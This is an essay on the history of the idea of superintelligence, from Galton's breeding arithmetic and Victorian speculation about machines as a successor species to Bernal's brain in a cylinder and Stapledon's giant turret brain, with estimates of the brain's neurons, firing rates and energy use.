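# The history of the idea of superintelligence and of what could be built

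## What superintelligence means and how it might be built

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds the best human minds in virtually all fields, whatever it is made of. Nobody had built one by December 2026, but writers have described such minds for over 150 years, and their picture of them has changed almost completely. In 1930 the British novelist Olaf Stapledon imagined a living human brain that filled a concrete turret some forty feet across and had electric pumps for a heart (*Last and First Men*, "Man Remakes Himself", Standard Ebooks text). Readers today think of software in a data centre. The history of the idea is largely a history of what people proposed to build, how they thought it would work, and why later writers judged some of the designs buildable and others not.

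### The definition

The standard definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom counts social skills and general wisdom among those fields, as well as creativity in science. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), quoted in *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025), uses slightly different wording and describes an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in "virtually all" the fields that matter. The older wording is stricter, since a machine that beat only the average adult at everything would not meet it.

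Neither version specifies what a superintelligence is made of. The 1998 paper mentions a digital computer, a network of computers and "cultured cortical tissue or what have you", so Stapledon's turret would qualify if it existed and did what the novel describes. Both versions also leave open whether a superintelligence would be conscious. A chess program does not qualify, however far it outplays people. Bostrom uses the term "domain-specific" superintelligence for systems that are vastly better than humans at one kind of task. Erler and Müller give as examples Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, and AlphaZero, which plays Go, chess and shogi. Without that qualifier, "superintelligence" means the general kind. "Greatly" and "virtually all" are not quantified, so people can reasonably disagree about whether a particular system qualifies.

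Bostrom's book also distinguishes three ways a mind might be superintelligent, which Katja Grace summarised for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 5* (2014). A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and its makers can improve it by adding members or organising them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all; the usual comparison is with the gap between humans and other animals.

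Grace's notes show how differently these behave. For example, a person running at ten times normal speed would find a single fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching side by side would save much less time. Grace infers that a fast mind can do anything a comparable collective can do, except perhaps when the collective's members know different things. Grace saw no obvious way to define a tenfold increase in quality.

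Groups are an awkward case for the definition. In 1998 Bostrom ruled out companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and do many things worse than a single brain, such as holding a real-time conversation. A group could count under the later scheme, but it would have to outperform people across nearly all fields, and no firm or university does. It is also unclear how much a group gains from adding members. One participant in the *Superintelligence 5* discussion compared four lists of significant advances with the growth of science, and estimated that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. By that estimate, thousands of times more scientists produced about as many recognised advances as before. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries, and one of them strongly doubted that a scientific establishment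 of eighteenth-century size could keep up the present pace. The participant posted no data with the estimate, so I would not rely on it, but anyone who hopes to reach superintelligence by adding people still needs to address it.

### The word

The word "superintelligence" is older than most proposals for building it. In *Superintelligence*, the linguist Brigitte Nerlich (2024) traces it through the Oxford English Dictionary, whose earliest quotation, from 1822, refers to God as the "Divine Superintelligence". From 1839 writers also used the word for spiritual or paranormal insight into things beyond normal human understanding. The sense of greater than normal intelligence dates from about 1876. Nerlich's examples of that sense are about people. A writer in 1916 sneered at the Germans' belief in their own super-intelligence, and the dictionary's latest quotation, from 2007, concerns film nerds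 whose superintelligence makes up for their social and physical limitations.

The word "superintelligence" slowly came to be used for machines. Nerlich's earliest find in a newspaper database was a 1977 review of Algis Budrys's novel *Michaelmas*, whose hero steers world events with the help of a self-aware artificial intelligence. A 1981 article described a "coming debate" over whether to build extremely intelligent machines. In Google's count of words in books, the word stays rare until about 2014, the year of Bostrom's book, and then rises sharply. Newspaper use also picks up that year and climbs very steeply from around 2022, which Nerlich says is probably due to the release of ChatGPT. By late 2025, the press quotations in Merriam-Webster's *Superintelligence* entry were about AI.

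The idea of superintelligence has a much longer record than the graphs suggest, because they count only uses of the word. Stapledon wrote of a "super-brain", and in the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine".

### The routes

A route is a way of producing a superintelligence. The proposals fall into six broad groups:

- Natural selection, or breeders in its place, could raise human intelligence over many generations; the modern versions are choosing among embryos by a genetic score and editing their genes.
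- Experimenters could enlarge a single brain beyond the limits of the skull, or keep an isolated brain (one outside its body, on an artificial blood supply) at work after the body has gone.
- Surgeons could implant electrodes that join a living brain to a computer.
- A network could connect many minds closely enough for them to solve problems that defeat each member alone.
- Technicians could scan a particular brain and reproduce its internal workings in software, which is whole brain emulation; a person's mind running in this form is an upload.
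- Engineers could program or train a machine without copying anybody's brain.

Where the result consists of living brain tissue, it is a biological superintelligence.

Bostrom described the steps of emulation in a 2014 article for The Conversation, *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*. Technicians would freeze a brain or turn it into a glassy solid, cut it into thin slices and pass the slices through an array of microscopes. Software would map the connections between the neurons. Technicians would then combine this map with models of how each type of neuron behaves and run the result on a large enough supercomputer.

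The same article divides the machine route by the source of the design. Programmers might borrow principles from the brain without worrying about the biological detail, or work out a design mathematically from first principles. They might also rely on brute computing power, for instance with genetic algorithms, which vary and select programs much as breeders do with animals. Bostrom preferred the mathematical approach because it would be more likely to force the programmers to understand what they were making.

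Implants are the vaguest of the proposals. Elon Musk has spoken of brain-computer interfaces that would eventually produce "superhuman intelligence", but Erler and Müller say the details are much less clear than the ambition.

### Possible, feasible, first

The statement that a superintelligence "can be built" may mean that physics allows it, that engineers could build it, or that one route would get there before the others. An argument for one of these claims does not settle the other two.

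Something is physically possible if no law of nature rules it out. AIXI, a mathematical specification of an ideal agent, does not meet even this standard. Bostrom notes that its code would be a superintelligent agent if it had enough computing power, but that the amount required is physically impossible. Most other proposals easily meet the standard, because the human brain already shows that matter can think.

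Engineering feasibility is a harder standard because it requires known or foreseeable parts, and enough time and money to put them together. Emulation illustrates the gap. According to Bostrom, it needs very sophisticated technologies but no deep theoretical breakthrough, so it mostly requires better tools. That leaves open whether anyone can make those tools at a price somebody will pay.

Bostrom's 2014 article says that several paths should lead to superintelligence eventually but that we don't know which will get there first, although his book of the same year does compare their prospects. Progress on one route can also speed up another. Bostrom expected that work on emulation would contribute to brain-inspired AI before anyone had even a distorted copy of a human mind running, and that genetically enhanced people would speed up computer science and so bring machine superintelligence sooner.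 A route can therefore be feasible and still never produce a superintelligence, because another route gets there first. The 1998 paper also warns that studies of physical feasibility can show, at best, what will happen if people want it to happen, and that even then they do not show when.

So it is more useful to ask practical questions about each proposal than to give a general yes or no. Do engineers already know the parts, or does the plan depend on a component that nobody can yet describe? Does the design keep working as it gets bigger? How long does one round of trial and correction take, and what does it cost?

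The possible ways of building a superintelligence differ in how long each trial takes. Breeders of human beings would have to wait about two decades to see how each generation turned out, and even in Stapledon's novel the great brain needs almost fifty years to reach the level of a bright adolescent. A programmer can change a small program and run it again within minutes, though the largest AI models take months to train. Grace's summary of Bostrom lists related advantages of digital minds, including that their makers could edit them easily without destroying anything and copy them as often as they liked.

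Cost also limits computing power. At the end of 1997 the fastest supercomputer performed 1.5 trillion operations a second, and the US government had ordered one twice as fast for $94 million. Bostrom concluded that even massive extra funding would bring only a very modest increase in computing power in the short term, so larger gains had to come from better chips.

### The brain in numbers

The scale of biological routes to superintelligence depends on a few facts about neurons, and copying the brain in software requires knowing the same facts.

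The estimate that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons comes from a 2009 study of four men's brains. The mean was 86.1 billion and the standard deviation 8.1 billion, from which Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated a 95% confidence interval for the true average of roughly 73 to 99 billion. A later study used the same counting method on five elderly women and found a mean of 67.3 billion, with an interval of about 61 to 73 billion. Goriely found no clear explanation for the difference and concluded that we do not know the number. Roberto Lent, who helped develop the method, defended the figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). He stressed the difficulty of post-mortem work on human brains, but recommended using the figure with caution. I think Goriely is right about the statistics, but the dispute matters little here because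 Bostrom's 1998 paper alone contains two estimates of the brain's computing power that differ by a factor of a thousand, far more than the difference between 61 and 99 billion neurons.

Neurons fire at a peak of around 200 times a second. Bostrom's 2014 book compares this with a processor running at 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times faster, in a passage that the research group AI Impacts reproduces in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. A clock cycle is not equivalent to a neuron firing, so the ratio is little guide to how fast either system thinks. The peak rate is also rough. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* derives a limit of 250 to 1,000 times a second from the few thousandths of a second a neuron needs to recover after firing. AI Impacts guesses that a typical neuron fires far less often, between 0.1 and 2 times a second on average,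 based on the brain's energy budget and recordings in animals. Estimating the brain's computing power involves multiplying by a firing rate, and in 1998 Bostrom used 100 times a second, at least fifty times the AI Impacts figure.

Signals travel along the fastest nerve fibres at up to 120 metres a second, but they are slower inside the brain. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter*, an electron-microscope study of three human brains, found no fibres thicker than 9 micrometres, which might allow about 30 metres a second. In *Developmental trajectory of transmission speed in the human brain*, van Blooijs, van den Boom and colleagues (2023) stimulated one spot on the surface of the brain and timed the response at another, using electrodes in 74 epilepsy patients. Over the longer connections, adult signals travelled at roughly 3 to 6 metres a second. Signals take longer to cross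 a larger brain, and crossing a forty-foot one would take a tenth of a second at 120 metres a second, or two seconds at 6.

The brain runs on about 20 watts, and living tissue still has the advantage over machines in energy use. *How does the brain do more with less energy?* (Wang, 2026) contrasts this figure with the enormous energy demands of artificial intelligence. The 20 watts end up as heat, which the blood has to carry away, so a larger brain would need the blood to deliver more fuel and remove more heat.

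## Evolved superhumans and evolving machines, 1859–1935

Educated Europeans long pictured living things on a Great Chain of Being, which ran from plants through animals and humans to angels and God, with every kind of creature fixed in its place. In an essay for Literary Hub, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang argues that people who believed in the Chain could hardly imagine a natural superhuman mind, because everything above humanity was supernatural. By the 1800s naturalists such as Lamarck were suggesting that species grow more complex over time, and Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) brought the idea that species change to the general public. Darwin described a branching process with no goal, but most readers pictured a line, which could continue past humanity.

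The history of the word fits this account, since writers used "superintelligence" for God decades before they used it for greater than normal intelligence. Voltaire's *Micromégas* (1752) fits less well, because its hero is a natural creature rather than an angel, a visitor from Sirius with nearly a thousand senses and a formidable mind. Writers before Darwin could therefore imagine a superior natural mind if it came from another world, but they lacked a process that could produce one on Earth.

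Lamarck proposed such a process fifty years before Darwin, and novelists continued to prefer his version of evolution. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Superman* finds that stories about superhumans echo Henri Bergson, the French philosopher of "creative evolution", more often than Darwin. In creative evolution, people might become something better because they badly wanted to.

Anyone who expected humanity to have a successor could look for it among human descendants or among machines.

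### Breeding a better human

To breed for intelligence, people first had to think of it as a quantity. Francis Galton, Darwin's half-cousin, argued in *Hereditary Genius* (1869) that men inherit their natural abilities. He divided men into grades of ability separated by equal intervals and used the bell curve to calculate how many belonged in each. His table has seven grades above the average, A to G, with X for everyone higher still, and a matching set below. Each interval is about 0.7 of a standard deviation, or a little over 10 points on a modern IQ scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

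| Grade | Share of men | Grade starts at about |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 4 | IQ 100 |
| B | 1 in 6 | IQ 110 |
| C | 1 in 16 | IQ 121 |
| D | 1 in 64 | IQ 131 |
| E | 1 in 413 | IQ 142 |
| F | 1 in 4,300 | IQ 152 |
| G | 1 in 79,000 | IQ 163 |
| X | 1 in 1,000,000 | IQ 173 |

Galton claimed that the numbers "depend on no uncertain hypothesis", although nobody had yet devised an intelligence test and he had borrowed the curve from other kinds of measurement. His case for inheritance was even weaker. He found that relatives of eminent men were eminent much more often than people in the general population. But eminent families also share money, schools and social connections, and Galton did not measure how strongly ability passes from parent to child.

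Without that measurement he could not say what breeding would achieve. In 1865 Galton had imagined marriages between gifted people, generation after generation, "according to rules of which we are now ignorant". Animal breeders worked out the main rule in the twentieth century. It is now called the breeder's equation:

gain per generation = heritability × selection difference

Heritability is the share of a population's variation that comes from genetic differences parents pass on. The selection difference is how far the chosen parents' average exceeds their population's average. The children keep only part of the parents' advantage, because the rest came from upbringing and luck.

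If heritability is 0.5 and the parents average 15 IQ points above their generation's mean, their children will average 7.5 points above it. At that rate, a rise of 100 points takes about 13 generations, or about 370 years at 28 years a generation. A programme that began with Galton's book would finish around 2240.

Even this estimate is optimistic. For parents to average 15 points above the mean, only roughly the top 38% of the population could have children, and each couple would need more than five to keep numbers steady. The calculation holds heritability at 0.5 throughout, though selection gradually uses up genetic variation. It also assumes that the breeders can measure ability accurately before people have children, that health and fertility do not suffer, and that thirteen generations of rulers and subjects stick to the plan. The meaning of an IQ of 200 is also unclear. If the bell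 curve held that far out, about one person in 76 billion would reach it, so nobody could calibrate a test at that level. Farmers have bred maize and chickens far outside the range of the founding stock, which suggests that the best human minds so far are not a fixed ceiling, but a human generation takes 28 years, much longer than a chicken's.

A stricter breeder would gain more at first. If only people in grade F or above had children, the parents would average about 57 points above the mean and the first generation would gain about 28. The United Kingdom had roughly 1,100 such men aged 20 to 40, according to Galton's table. If each had five children with a woman of the same grade, the next generation would number about 5,500. Only one or two of them would be as exceptional in their own generation as their parents had been in the old population, so the breeder could not select as strictly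 again.

Breeding would also multiply clever people long before it produced a new kind of mind. If everyone rose by one grade, which would take less than two generations at 7.5 points per generation, the number of men in G or X would rise from 15 in a million to 248. That would matter a great deal to a university, but the most able man in the country would be only one grade better than before. Galton later named his programme eugenics, and people have disputed it ever since. Its methods were widely understood, but it was hopelessly slow. Embryo selection, its modern relative, is also slow because the embryos must grow up.

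### How novelists avoided the wait

H. G. Wells's 1893 article "Man of the Year Million" imagines that evolution will eventually give humans enormous brains and withered bodies. They will hop about on large hands and feed by soaking in nutritive fluid. A fictitious professor argues that humans depend on intelligence as birds depend on flight, and that cabs and trains have made strong legs unnecessary. In his account, athletic men therefore fail in business and do not marry, so cleverer men father the next generation. The hand survives because the brain needs it. The professor cites a parasitic crustacean, whose digestive tract has shrunk to a useless solid cord, as a precedent for losing the gut.

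Much of this was respectable biology in its day, though *Punch* ran a mocking poem and a drawing of Wells's future humans. Anne Stiles, in *Literature in Mind* (2009), traces it to Thomas Huxley, who taught Wells, and to a wider literature on genius and insanity. Galton, the journalist John Ferguson Nisbet and the physician Max Nordau all argued that humanity had gained larger brains at the expense of muscular strength, moral sensibility and reproductive capacity. The loss of reproductive capacity conflicts with Wells's idea, however. Brains would grow as Wells described only if brainy people left more children than athletes did, and people with less reproductive capacity would leave fewer.

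In J. D. Beresford's *The Hampdenshire Wonder* (1911), a superhuman mind appears in a single birth. Chiang says critics generally consider it the first novel about superhuman intelligence, though the *Superman* entry lists an earlier mental and physical giant, the hero of Luther Marshall's *Thomas Boobig* (1895). Beresford's Ginger Stott is a famous cricketer who wants a son without any habits, so that he can teach the boy to play better than anyone. His wife, Ellen Mary, takes charge of avoiding habits before the birth. Their son Victor is born with an ordinary body, a huge head and a mind superior to everyone else's.

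The narrator's theory is that habit has been "the great restraining force in the evolution of man". Chiang finds the logic unclear and connects it with maternal impression, the old medical belief that a pregnant woman's state of mind shapes her child. Bergson is probably another influence. In Beresford's novel, published in America as *The Wonder*, the narrator is reading Bergson's *Time and Free Will* on a train when a woman gets in with the extraordinary baby. The idea was already out of date as biology, because August Weismann had been arguing since the 1880s that children do not inherit what their parents acquire. It is also doubtful as psychology, because habits let people walk and read without thinking about each step or letter. A child without habits would have less attention to spare for mathematics.

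In Edmond Hamilton's "The Man Who Evolved" (1931), a man named Pollard speeds up evolution in his own body. At first he becomes stronger and cleverer, but as he continues, his body wastes away and his brain swells. Hamilton adopted the idea, which most readers had wrongly found in Darwin, that evolution follows a straight line. Natural selection needs a population whose members vary and leave different numbers of descendants, so it can't act on one man in a laboratory. Evolution also has no preset sequence of future stages that he could speed through.

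Olaf Stapledon's *Odd John* (1935) also starts with an exceptional child and offers no repeatable method for producing one. Its narrator mentions Victor Stott, the child in Beresford's novel, as a real historical figure. Unlike Victor, John is practical. He learns to fight after meeting a bully, and after interviewing an industrialist he decides to get rich because money will buy him independence. Stapledon could therefore ask what a superior mind would do among people who might fear it, which is a separate question from how to produce one.

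### Machines as the next species

The idea that machines would succeed humans appeared in print before any of these superhumans. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand, published a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* in a Christchurch newspaper under the name Cellarius. He compared the simple lever with the engines of the steamship *Great Eastern* and concluded that machines were developing far faster than plants or animals. People kept and improved the machines that served them, so usefulness played the role of natural selection. Inventors were also giving machines more and more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which Butler expected to be to machines what intellect has been to humans. He thought humans would eventually live under machines much as horses and dogs live under humans, and would probably be well looked after.

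Butler makes his best engineering point in a footnote about his tobacco pipe. The little knob under the bowl was once a broad, flat foot that kept the hot pipe off the table, and it had shrunk after smokers stopped needing it. Butler thought such leftovers were rarer in machines than in animals because human selection works faster than natural selection. A pipe-maker can drop a useless part from the next pipe, while Galton's breeder would have to wait a generation to see any result.

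The letter is much weaker on how machines would think or multiply. Butler did not explain how self-regulation would turn into intellect, and he admitted that machines might develop reproductive organs only "in a manner which we are hardly yet able to conceive". He ended by calling for the immediate destruction of every machine. According to Taylor and Dorin's chapter *Babbage Meets Darwin* (2020), commentators still disagree about whether he meant to support Darwin or criticise him.

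The idea of machines making machines predates the *Origin* by at least fifteen years. Taylor and Dorin quote Benjamin Disraeli's novel *Coningsby* (1844), whose narrator calls the sight "the mystery of mysteries". Darwin's readers added the idea that the copies might vary and improve. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), Butler explained the copying by looking at industry as a whole. No steam engine makes another steam engine, but each part has its own "special breeders", machines that make only that part. He therefore called a complicated machine "a city or society". This is a fair description of a factory town, but people still run the factories, and Butler's account depends on them. They improve the machines because it pays, and machines benefit from the human preference for comfort.

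As a young man, the Cambridge economist Alfred Marshall produced the most detailed design of the period in a talk called "Ye Machine" (about 1867). Almost nobody knew of it, because it stayed unpublished until 1994. According to Taylor and Dorin's *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), the machine was supposed to learn by connecting some of its many wheels. Whenever two wheels turn at the same time, the machine joins them with a light band, and it tightens the band each time this happens again. Eventually turning one wheel turns the other, so the machine has learned to associate two events. Marshall thought that good and bad results could train its actions as well.

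Marshall then added a second layer of machinery, which he called the Cerebrum, so that the machine could work through a series of future events before acting. The machine might also make slightly different copies of itself, and the copies that were best at finding fuel would last longest. He thought a very powerful machine might "discover laws that we have not yet attained to". That comes close to superintelligence, and Marshall was the only one of these writers to suggest how the thinking might work. He meant the machine as a thought experiment, and it could hardly have been built in brass. He left the number of wheels "indefinite", but a brain has tens of billions of neurons, each connected to many others.

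George Eliot gave the dispute its clearest form in "Shadows of the Coming Race", a chapter of *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879). Her optimist, Trost, says that machines are only extensions of human limbs and would stop without people to build them, feed them and read their dials. Theophrastus, the narrator, answers with Trost's own belief that better machines need less tending. If that continues, they may one day supply, repair and reproduce themselves, and natural selection would then favour them over us. Trost therefore cannot assume that machines will always need people, but Theophrastus does not explain how they would become self-sufficient, and he himself says that nobody really holds these views.

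Eliot also separated intelligence from consciousness. Her machines do work as intricate as human language with "no consciousness there even to enjoy the silence". Butler complained that she had "cribbed" *Erewhon*. Taylor and Dorin think she could have reached the ideas independently, because she had read the *Origin* within days of its publication and knew Darwin.

The American author Wilford Hall raised the hardest objection in 1891. He seems to have accepted that a machine might copy itself, but pointed out that no inventor expects a machine to produce others "still more complex than itself". None of the Victorian writers had an answer, so they could not explain how their machines would advance by reproducing. Taylor and Dorin credit the mathematician John von Neumann with refuting Hall about fifty years later, when rigorous theory of self-reproducing machines began. A self-copying machine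 has to copy its instructions as well as its parts, and Karel Čapek came near this part of the problem in his play *R.U.R.* (1920), which gave English the word "robot". His robots run most of the factory that makes them, but cannot make more robots without a written formula that the humans keep in a safe.

Other writers skipped such difficulties. Joshua Glenn, in *Radium Age AI* (2022), describes Frigyes Karinthy's *Voyage to Faremido* (1916), in which benevolent machine people regard organic life as a disease and the reader never learns where they came from. Five years before he wrote about Pollard, Hamilton published "The Metal Giants" (1926), about an inventor who applies electrical vibrations to a metal brain until it shows faint signs of consciousness. The brain later builds an army of robots 300 feet tall. Neither of Hamilton's stories is better than the other as engineering. When Taylor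 and Dorin published their history in 2018, no one had yet built a large mechanical machine that could reproduce itself.

### Why the superhumans die young

Most of the superhumans in these stories die before they achieve much. Victor ignores a hostile clergyman and a warning that ignorant people may turn to brute force, and he loses his life. Pollard degenerates before he can act on his plan to conquer humankind. John survives long enough to find older superhumans who have chosen to stay hidden, and then to found a colony with others of his kind. When the world's governments decide the colony is a threat, its members choose to die rather than fight everyone else.

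Chiang thinks the deaths solve a problem for the writer, who cannot easily show what a mind far above his own would do. In the 1960s Vernor Vinge submitted a story about a character with such a mind to John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*. Campbell rejected it, writing, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

Campbell was right about quality of thought, because an author would have to think a superior thought before showing it. Speed is easier to imitate, since the author can spend a month on a reply that the character gives at once. Stapledon gets round the problem of quality by having the five-year-old John announce that he has "finished number", without showing any of the mathematics. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Intelligence*, readers often have to take such characters' intelligence on trust. The entry also describes a partial solution,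 which is to start with a mind well below the author's. In Daniel Keyes's "Flowers for Algernon" (1959), a man of very low intelligence records his growing intelligence in diaries, so for much of the story Keyes could draw on abilities he had himself.

The difficulty of imagining superior thoughts explains why these writers don't show their heroes' thinking better than it explains why the heroes die. From 1940 A. E. van Vogt and others wrote about superhumans who survive and triumph, although van Vogt could imagine superior thoughts no better than Beresford could and left them obscure. According to the *Superman* entry, most earlier writers sided with the superhuman against contemporary society but conceded that it had no place for him, so his death completed their case against it. Beresford also had his own reason. After Victor's downfall, the landowner who had lent the boy his library concludes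 that people enjoy only unsolved problems, and that perfect knowledge "implies the peace of death".

Butler and Eliot did not need to kill off any characters, because they described machines as a species, from a distance, and never had to write a scene in which a machine explained an idea. Vinge later applied Campbell's objection to the real future. In 1993 he argued that computers would lead to superhuman minds within decades, and proposed the word "singularity" for the date after which nobody could imagine what would happen.

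## Enlarged and preserved brains, 1923–1945

Breeding people for intelligence is slow because each generation has to grow up, and breeders cannot be very selective about parents because a woman can bear only a few children. Between 1923 and 1930, three British writers looked for ways around these limits. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed moving reproduction into the laboratory. The physicist J. D. Bernal thought surgeons should take the brain out of the body, and Olaf Stapledon imagined a brain too big for any body to carry.

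### Growing children outside the womb

Haldane's *Daedalus; or, Science and the future* grew out of a 1923 lecture. In it he mocked the eugenics of the day, calling the eugenic official a compound of "the policeman, the priest and the procurer". He expected biologists to achieve what the eugenists wanted by other means, chiefly ectogenesis, the growth of a baby outside the mother's body.

He set out the idea in an imaginary essay by "a rather stupid undergraduate" 150 years in the future. In the essay, the first ectogenetic child is born in 1951 and France produces 60,000 a year by 1968, according to a 1925 review, the World Socialist Movement's *What is the Future of Civilisation?* By the undergraduate's time, women bear fewer than 30 per cent of the country's children, according to a passage reprinted in the University of Birmingham's *Ectogenesis*. Laboratories in the essay keep an ovary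 alive in fluid for up to twenty years. It produces an egg every month, and technicians can fertilise nine in ten of the eggs and grow the embryos for nine months.

At that rate one woman could have about 216 children, so roughly one woman in a hundred could supply the next generation. If the laboratories chose the most intelligent 1 per cent of both sexes, the parents would average about 40 IQ points above the population. With a heritability of 0.5, their children would average about 20 points above it, compared with 7.5 points for the children of parents who average 15 above. Haldane's method would therefore make breeding much more powerful, but it would do little to shorten the wait, and such a small group of parents would use up genetic variation sooner.

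Haldane also expected people to see every biological invention as a perversion at first and later to accept it as a custom that nobody questions. His example was drinking cow's milk, which would disgust anyone new to the practice. In vitro fertilisation has followed this course fairly closely since the first birth in 1978, although doctors still place the embryo in a womb. Full ectogenesis would remove one limit on brain size, because a baby's skull would no longer have to fit through its mother's pelvis.

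### Bernal's brain in a cylinder

In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), Bernal thought neither eugenics nor Haldane's approach went far enough. Eugenics and good medicine might produce the best people the species allows, but would not change the species. Altering the germ cells, which Bernal called Haldane's favourite method, could change humans as breeders have changed dogs and goldfish, but he objected that it would be slow and "finally limited by the possibilities of flesh and blood". Surgery on living adults would not require waiting for anyone to grow up, and could use materials that no animal can grow.

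Bernal saw this as a continuation of what people already did with spectacles and clothes, which work almost as parts of the body. The next step was to put such additions inside living tissue. He also thought the body served the mind very inefficiently, since a civilised worker's limbs took nine-tenths of the energy in food. That figure is too high for the limbs alone, but he was right that most of the energy doesn't go to the brain, which uses only about 20 of the roughly 100 watts a resting body needs.

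Bernal presented the rest of the proposal as a fable. An eminent physiologist breaks his neck, or wears his body out, and must give up either his body or his life. Surgeons keep his brain alive by supplying it with fresh blood. Bernal thought a brain with no contact with the world would be as good as dead, so the surgeons also attach its nerves to instruments that send and receive electrical signals.

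Later, people have the operation without waiting for an accident. They spend 60 to 120 years in an ordinary body, occupied with dancing, poetry and love-making, and after the operation they learn to use their new senses and limbs. The brain sits in a short, rigid cylinder, surrounded by fluid circulating at an even temperature. Its arteries and veins connect to an artificial heart, lungs and digestive system, which engineers might assemble largely from living organs. The eyes look into an optical box that switches between periscopes, telescopes, microscopes and television. Motor nerves control appendages ranging from tiny manipulators to powerful levers, and the brain has tools to repair its own blood supply. The brain seldom travels, because it can work through distant instruments.

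So far the brain is no more intelligent than before. It lives for 300 or perhaps 1,000 years and perceives more, which would help a scientist, but the large gain comes from connecting it to other brains. Bernal argued that if surgeons can connect a nerve to an electrical device, they can also connect it to a brain cell in another person, by wire or by radio. People would first use the link to pass thoughts to one another. As the connections became permanent, several brains would begin to work as one, which Bernal called a compound mind. Each brain would keep some individuality because it would have denser connections inside it than to its neighbours. Some members would specialise in perception and others in looking after the group. New brains would replace those that died, and the group would keep the memories that the dead members had shared.

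The argument for the compound mind is much weaker than the one for the cylinder. An engineer can find out what a motor nerve does by watching which muscle contracts when it fires. A cell deep in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has no obvious meaning of this kind, and another person's brain contains no matching cell. Both brains would have to learn what each other's signals meant, much as Bernal's patients learn to use new eyes.

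They would also need many connections. The two halves of a human brain communicate through a bundle of about 200 million fibres. If each fibre fired once a second, a radio link would have to carry a few billion bits a second, which modern equipment can do. Attaching 200 million wires to a living brain would be harder, and even modern implants have far fewer.

Bernal ended by imagining partly artificial brains. Manufactured living material would take over memory and reflexes, and the brain would spread out across a large space in separate groups of cells, where repairers could reach every part. He asserted, without argument, that replacing a brain cell with "a synthetic apparatus" would not interrupt consciousness. Later writers on uploading made a similar claim about replacing neurons with software.

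In a later chapter Bernal identified a serious danger in the plan. The human mind had always evolved together with a body, so changing the body would affect the mind unpredictably. The effects might greatly increase the mind's powers or "wreck the whole organism". He expected people to go ahead without considering the question.

### Stapledon's great brains

Stapledon's *Last and First Men* (1930) follows a series of human species over about two billion years. The Third Men, a six-fingered species, set out to create their own successor. They breed selectively, alter the hereditary factors in germ cells, alter the fertilised egg and manipulate the body as it grows. Galton had proposed selective breeding. The other methods depend on growing germ cells and embryos in artificial conditions, as Haldane had imagined.

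After several thousand years of failures, the experimenters produce a brain twelve feet across by holding back the growth of the body and the lower parts of the brain and stimulating the cerebral hemispheres, the large upper part on which human thought chiefly depends. Only the arms and hands reach a useful size, and they are anchored in the masonry of the creature's house. An electric pump serves as the heart, and a chemical factory replaces the digestive organs and most of the glands. The lungs are a room full of oxidising tubes with a fan. The eyes sit on five-foot stalks, and each can move its lens aside so that the retina touches an optical instrument directly.

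The creature does well until the second year, when it begins to suffer pain and mental disturbance. It dies insane after four years, from the weight of its own brain and faults in its blood chemistry.

The experimenters fail for another four hundred years and then change the layout. They build a circular turret of reinforced concrete, forty feet across, and divide it with partitions covered in pigeon-holes. The cells of the growing brain spread into the pigeon-holes and never form ordinary hemispheres. Tubes carry blood and chemicals to every part, passages give attendants access, and dials show changes in temperature and pressure.

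This brain takes eight years to fill its turret, and by then it has the mind of a newborn baby. After its slow childhood, it needs only another decade to learn everything the Third Men can teach and to reject much of it as folly. It then works out relativity and quantum theory and becomes the absolute ruler of the state that built it.

The great brain has curiosity and an urge to build, but it lacks fear, anger, sexual feeling and tenderness. It responds to its servants' devotion with only cold approval. It still governs them skilfully, because it has studied their behaviour closely enough to predict what they will tolerate. Stapledon therefore did not assume that a more intelligent mind would be kinder. Bernal had left open whether his mechanised people would have emotions, and expected any feelings they had to be under conscious control.

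### The brain in a box

Fiction writers described living brains kept in containers long before Bernal. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Brain in a Box* lists examples from as early as 1860, the date of a story by Louis Ulbach, and includes a "Great Brain" on Mars in a 1908 novel by Gustave Le Rouge. The American pulps, cheap fiction magazines that were popular between the wars, published many more. In M. H. Hasta's "The Talking Brain" (1926), the brain uses its first message, in Morse code, to ask for death. In H. P. Lovecraft's "The Whisperer in Darkness" (1931), aliens carry human brains through space in metal cylinders.

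David H. Keller's stories come closest to the scientific proposals. In "The Eternal Professors", published the same year as Bernal's book, 200 professors have their heads removed and their brains linked together forever. In "The Cerebral Library" (1931), people read a book a day for five years, about 1,800 books each, and are then killed so that their brains can be kept in jars as a reference collection. In Eando Binder's *Enslaved Brains* (1934), captive brains control automated factories. In the early 1930s, a brain was the only thing anyone knew of that could both look up information and run a factory. Computers were doing both within a few decades.

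Few of these writers explained why a brain should become more powerful in a jar, and many just gave it psychic powers. In Curt Siodmak's *Donovan's Brain* (1942), a ruthless millionaire's brain grows in its tank and takes control of other people's minds. C. S. Lewis rejected the idea in *That Hideous Strength* (1945), where scientists keep a guillotined man's head on life support and evil spirits speak through it. Lewis wrote in the preface that he admired Stapledon's invention, though not his philosophy.

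### What a giant brain would need

Stapledon gave enough measurements for a rough estimate of the heat his giant brain would produce. A sphere twelve feet across holds about 25,600 litres, nearly 20,000 times the volume of a human brain. If its tissue produced heat at the same rate as a human brain, which gives off 20 watts, the total would be about 400 kilowatts. Because volume grows faster than surface area, each square metre of its surface would have to shed 27 times as much heat as the same area of a human brain.

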